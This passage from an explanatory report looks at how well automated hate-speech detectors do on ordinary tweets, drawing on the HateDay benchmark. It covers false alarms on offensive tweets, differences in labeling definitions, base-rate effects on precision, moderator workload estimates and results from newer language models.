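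Classifiers still have trouble separating hateful tweets from offensive ones, the distinction Davidson and colleagues wanted them to learn in 2017. Among the 50 tweets with the highest scores in each sample, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. In the English and American samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the list, which a moderator would see first. Davidson's dataset has many examples of offensive tweets, but ordinary Twitter also has far more offensive tweets than hateful ones, so even a classifier that tells them apart fairly well produces many false alarms.

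Other false alarms had no offensive content. Some quoted or reported hate speech, like a tweet asking whether it was "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without seeing the conversation.

The missed tweets were often about politics or gender, and annotators had disagreed about them more often than about hateful tweets in general. The detectors may have missed the political tweets because they followed their training labels. *HateDay* counts an attack on people for their politics as hate, but Founta's list of attributes and most other definitions of hate speech don't include political opinions. Some of the misses therefore come from differences in labeling, like those between the three datasets, and a detector built for a narrower definition would look worse here than it is.

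The English results are also uncertain because the sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets. If a few of them ranked higher or lower, the average precision of 10% could change noticeably, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap with the 59% on the existing datasets.

Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much such detectors would help human moderators. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day in English. If 0.4% of tweets are hateful and moderators catch 80% of them, about one in thirty of the tweets they read would be hateful. If they read only the top-scoring 1% of tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages. The companies' own systems may do better because they can also use user reports, account history and the surrounding conversation.

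### Stronger models

*HateDay* tested two small language models from 2024, and current models are far better at understanding sentences. The inexpensive models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 reached a balanced accuracy of about 96% on *HateCheck*. If they found 96% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, their precision on ordinary English tweets would still be only 9%. The actual false positive rate should be much lower, because *HateCheck*'s harmless sentences are designed to be confusing and most tweets aren't. But we can't tell from a *HateCheck* score whether the rate is 1%, which would give a precision of 28% at this base rate, or 0.1%, which would give 79%.

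Results outside *HateCheck*, such as GPT-5.1's low precision on ordinary tweets, are less encouraging. Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, found that small models trained for the task beat the frontier models of the time at classifying YouTube comments in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The best small model classified 86% of the comments correctly, seven percentage points more than the frontier models. Models have little training text in Tigrinya, so the result is weak evidence about English. Running current models on *HateDay*'s English sample, with instructions that spell out its definition, including political hate, would give a direct answer for English.
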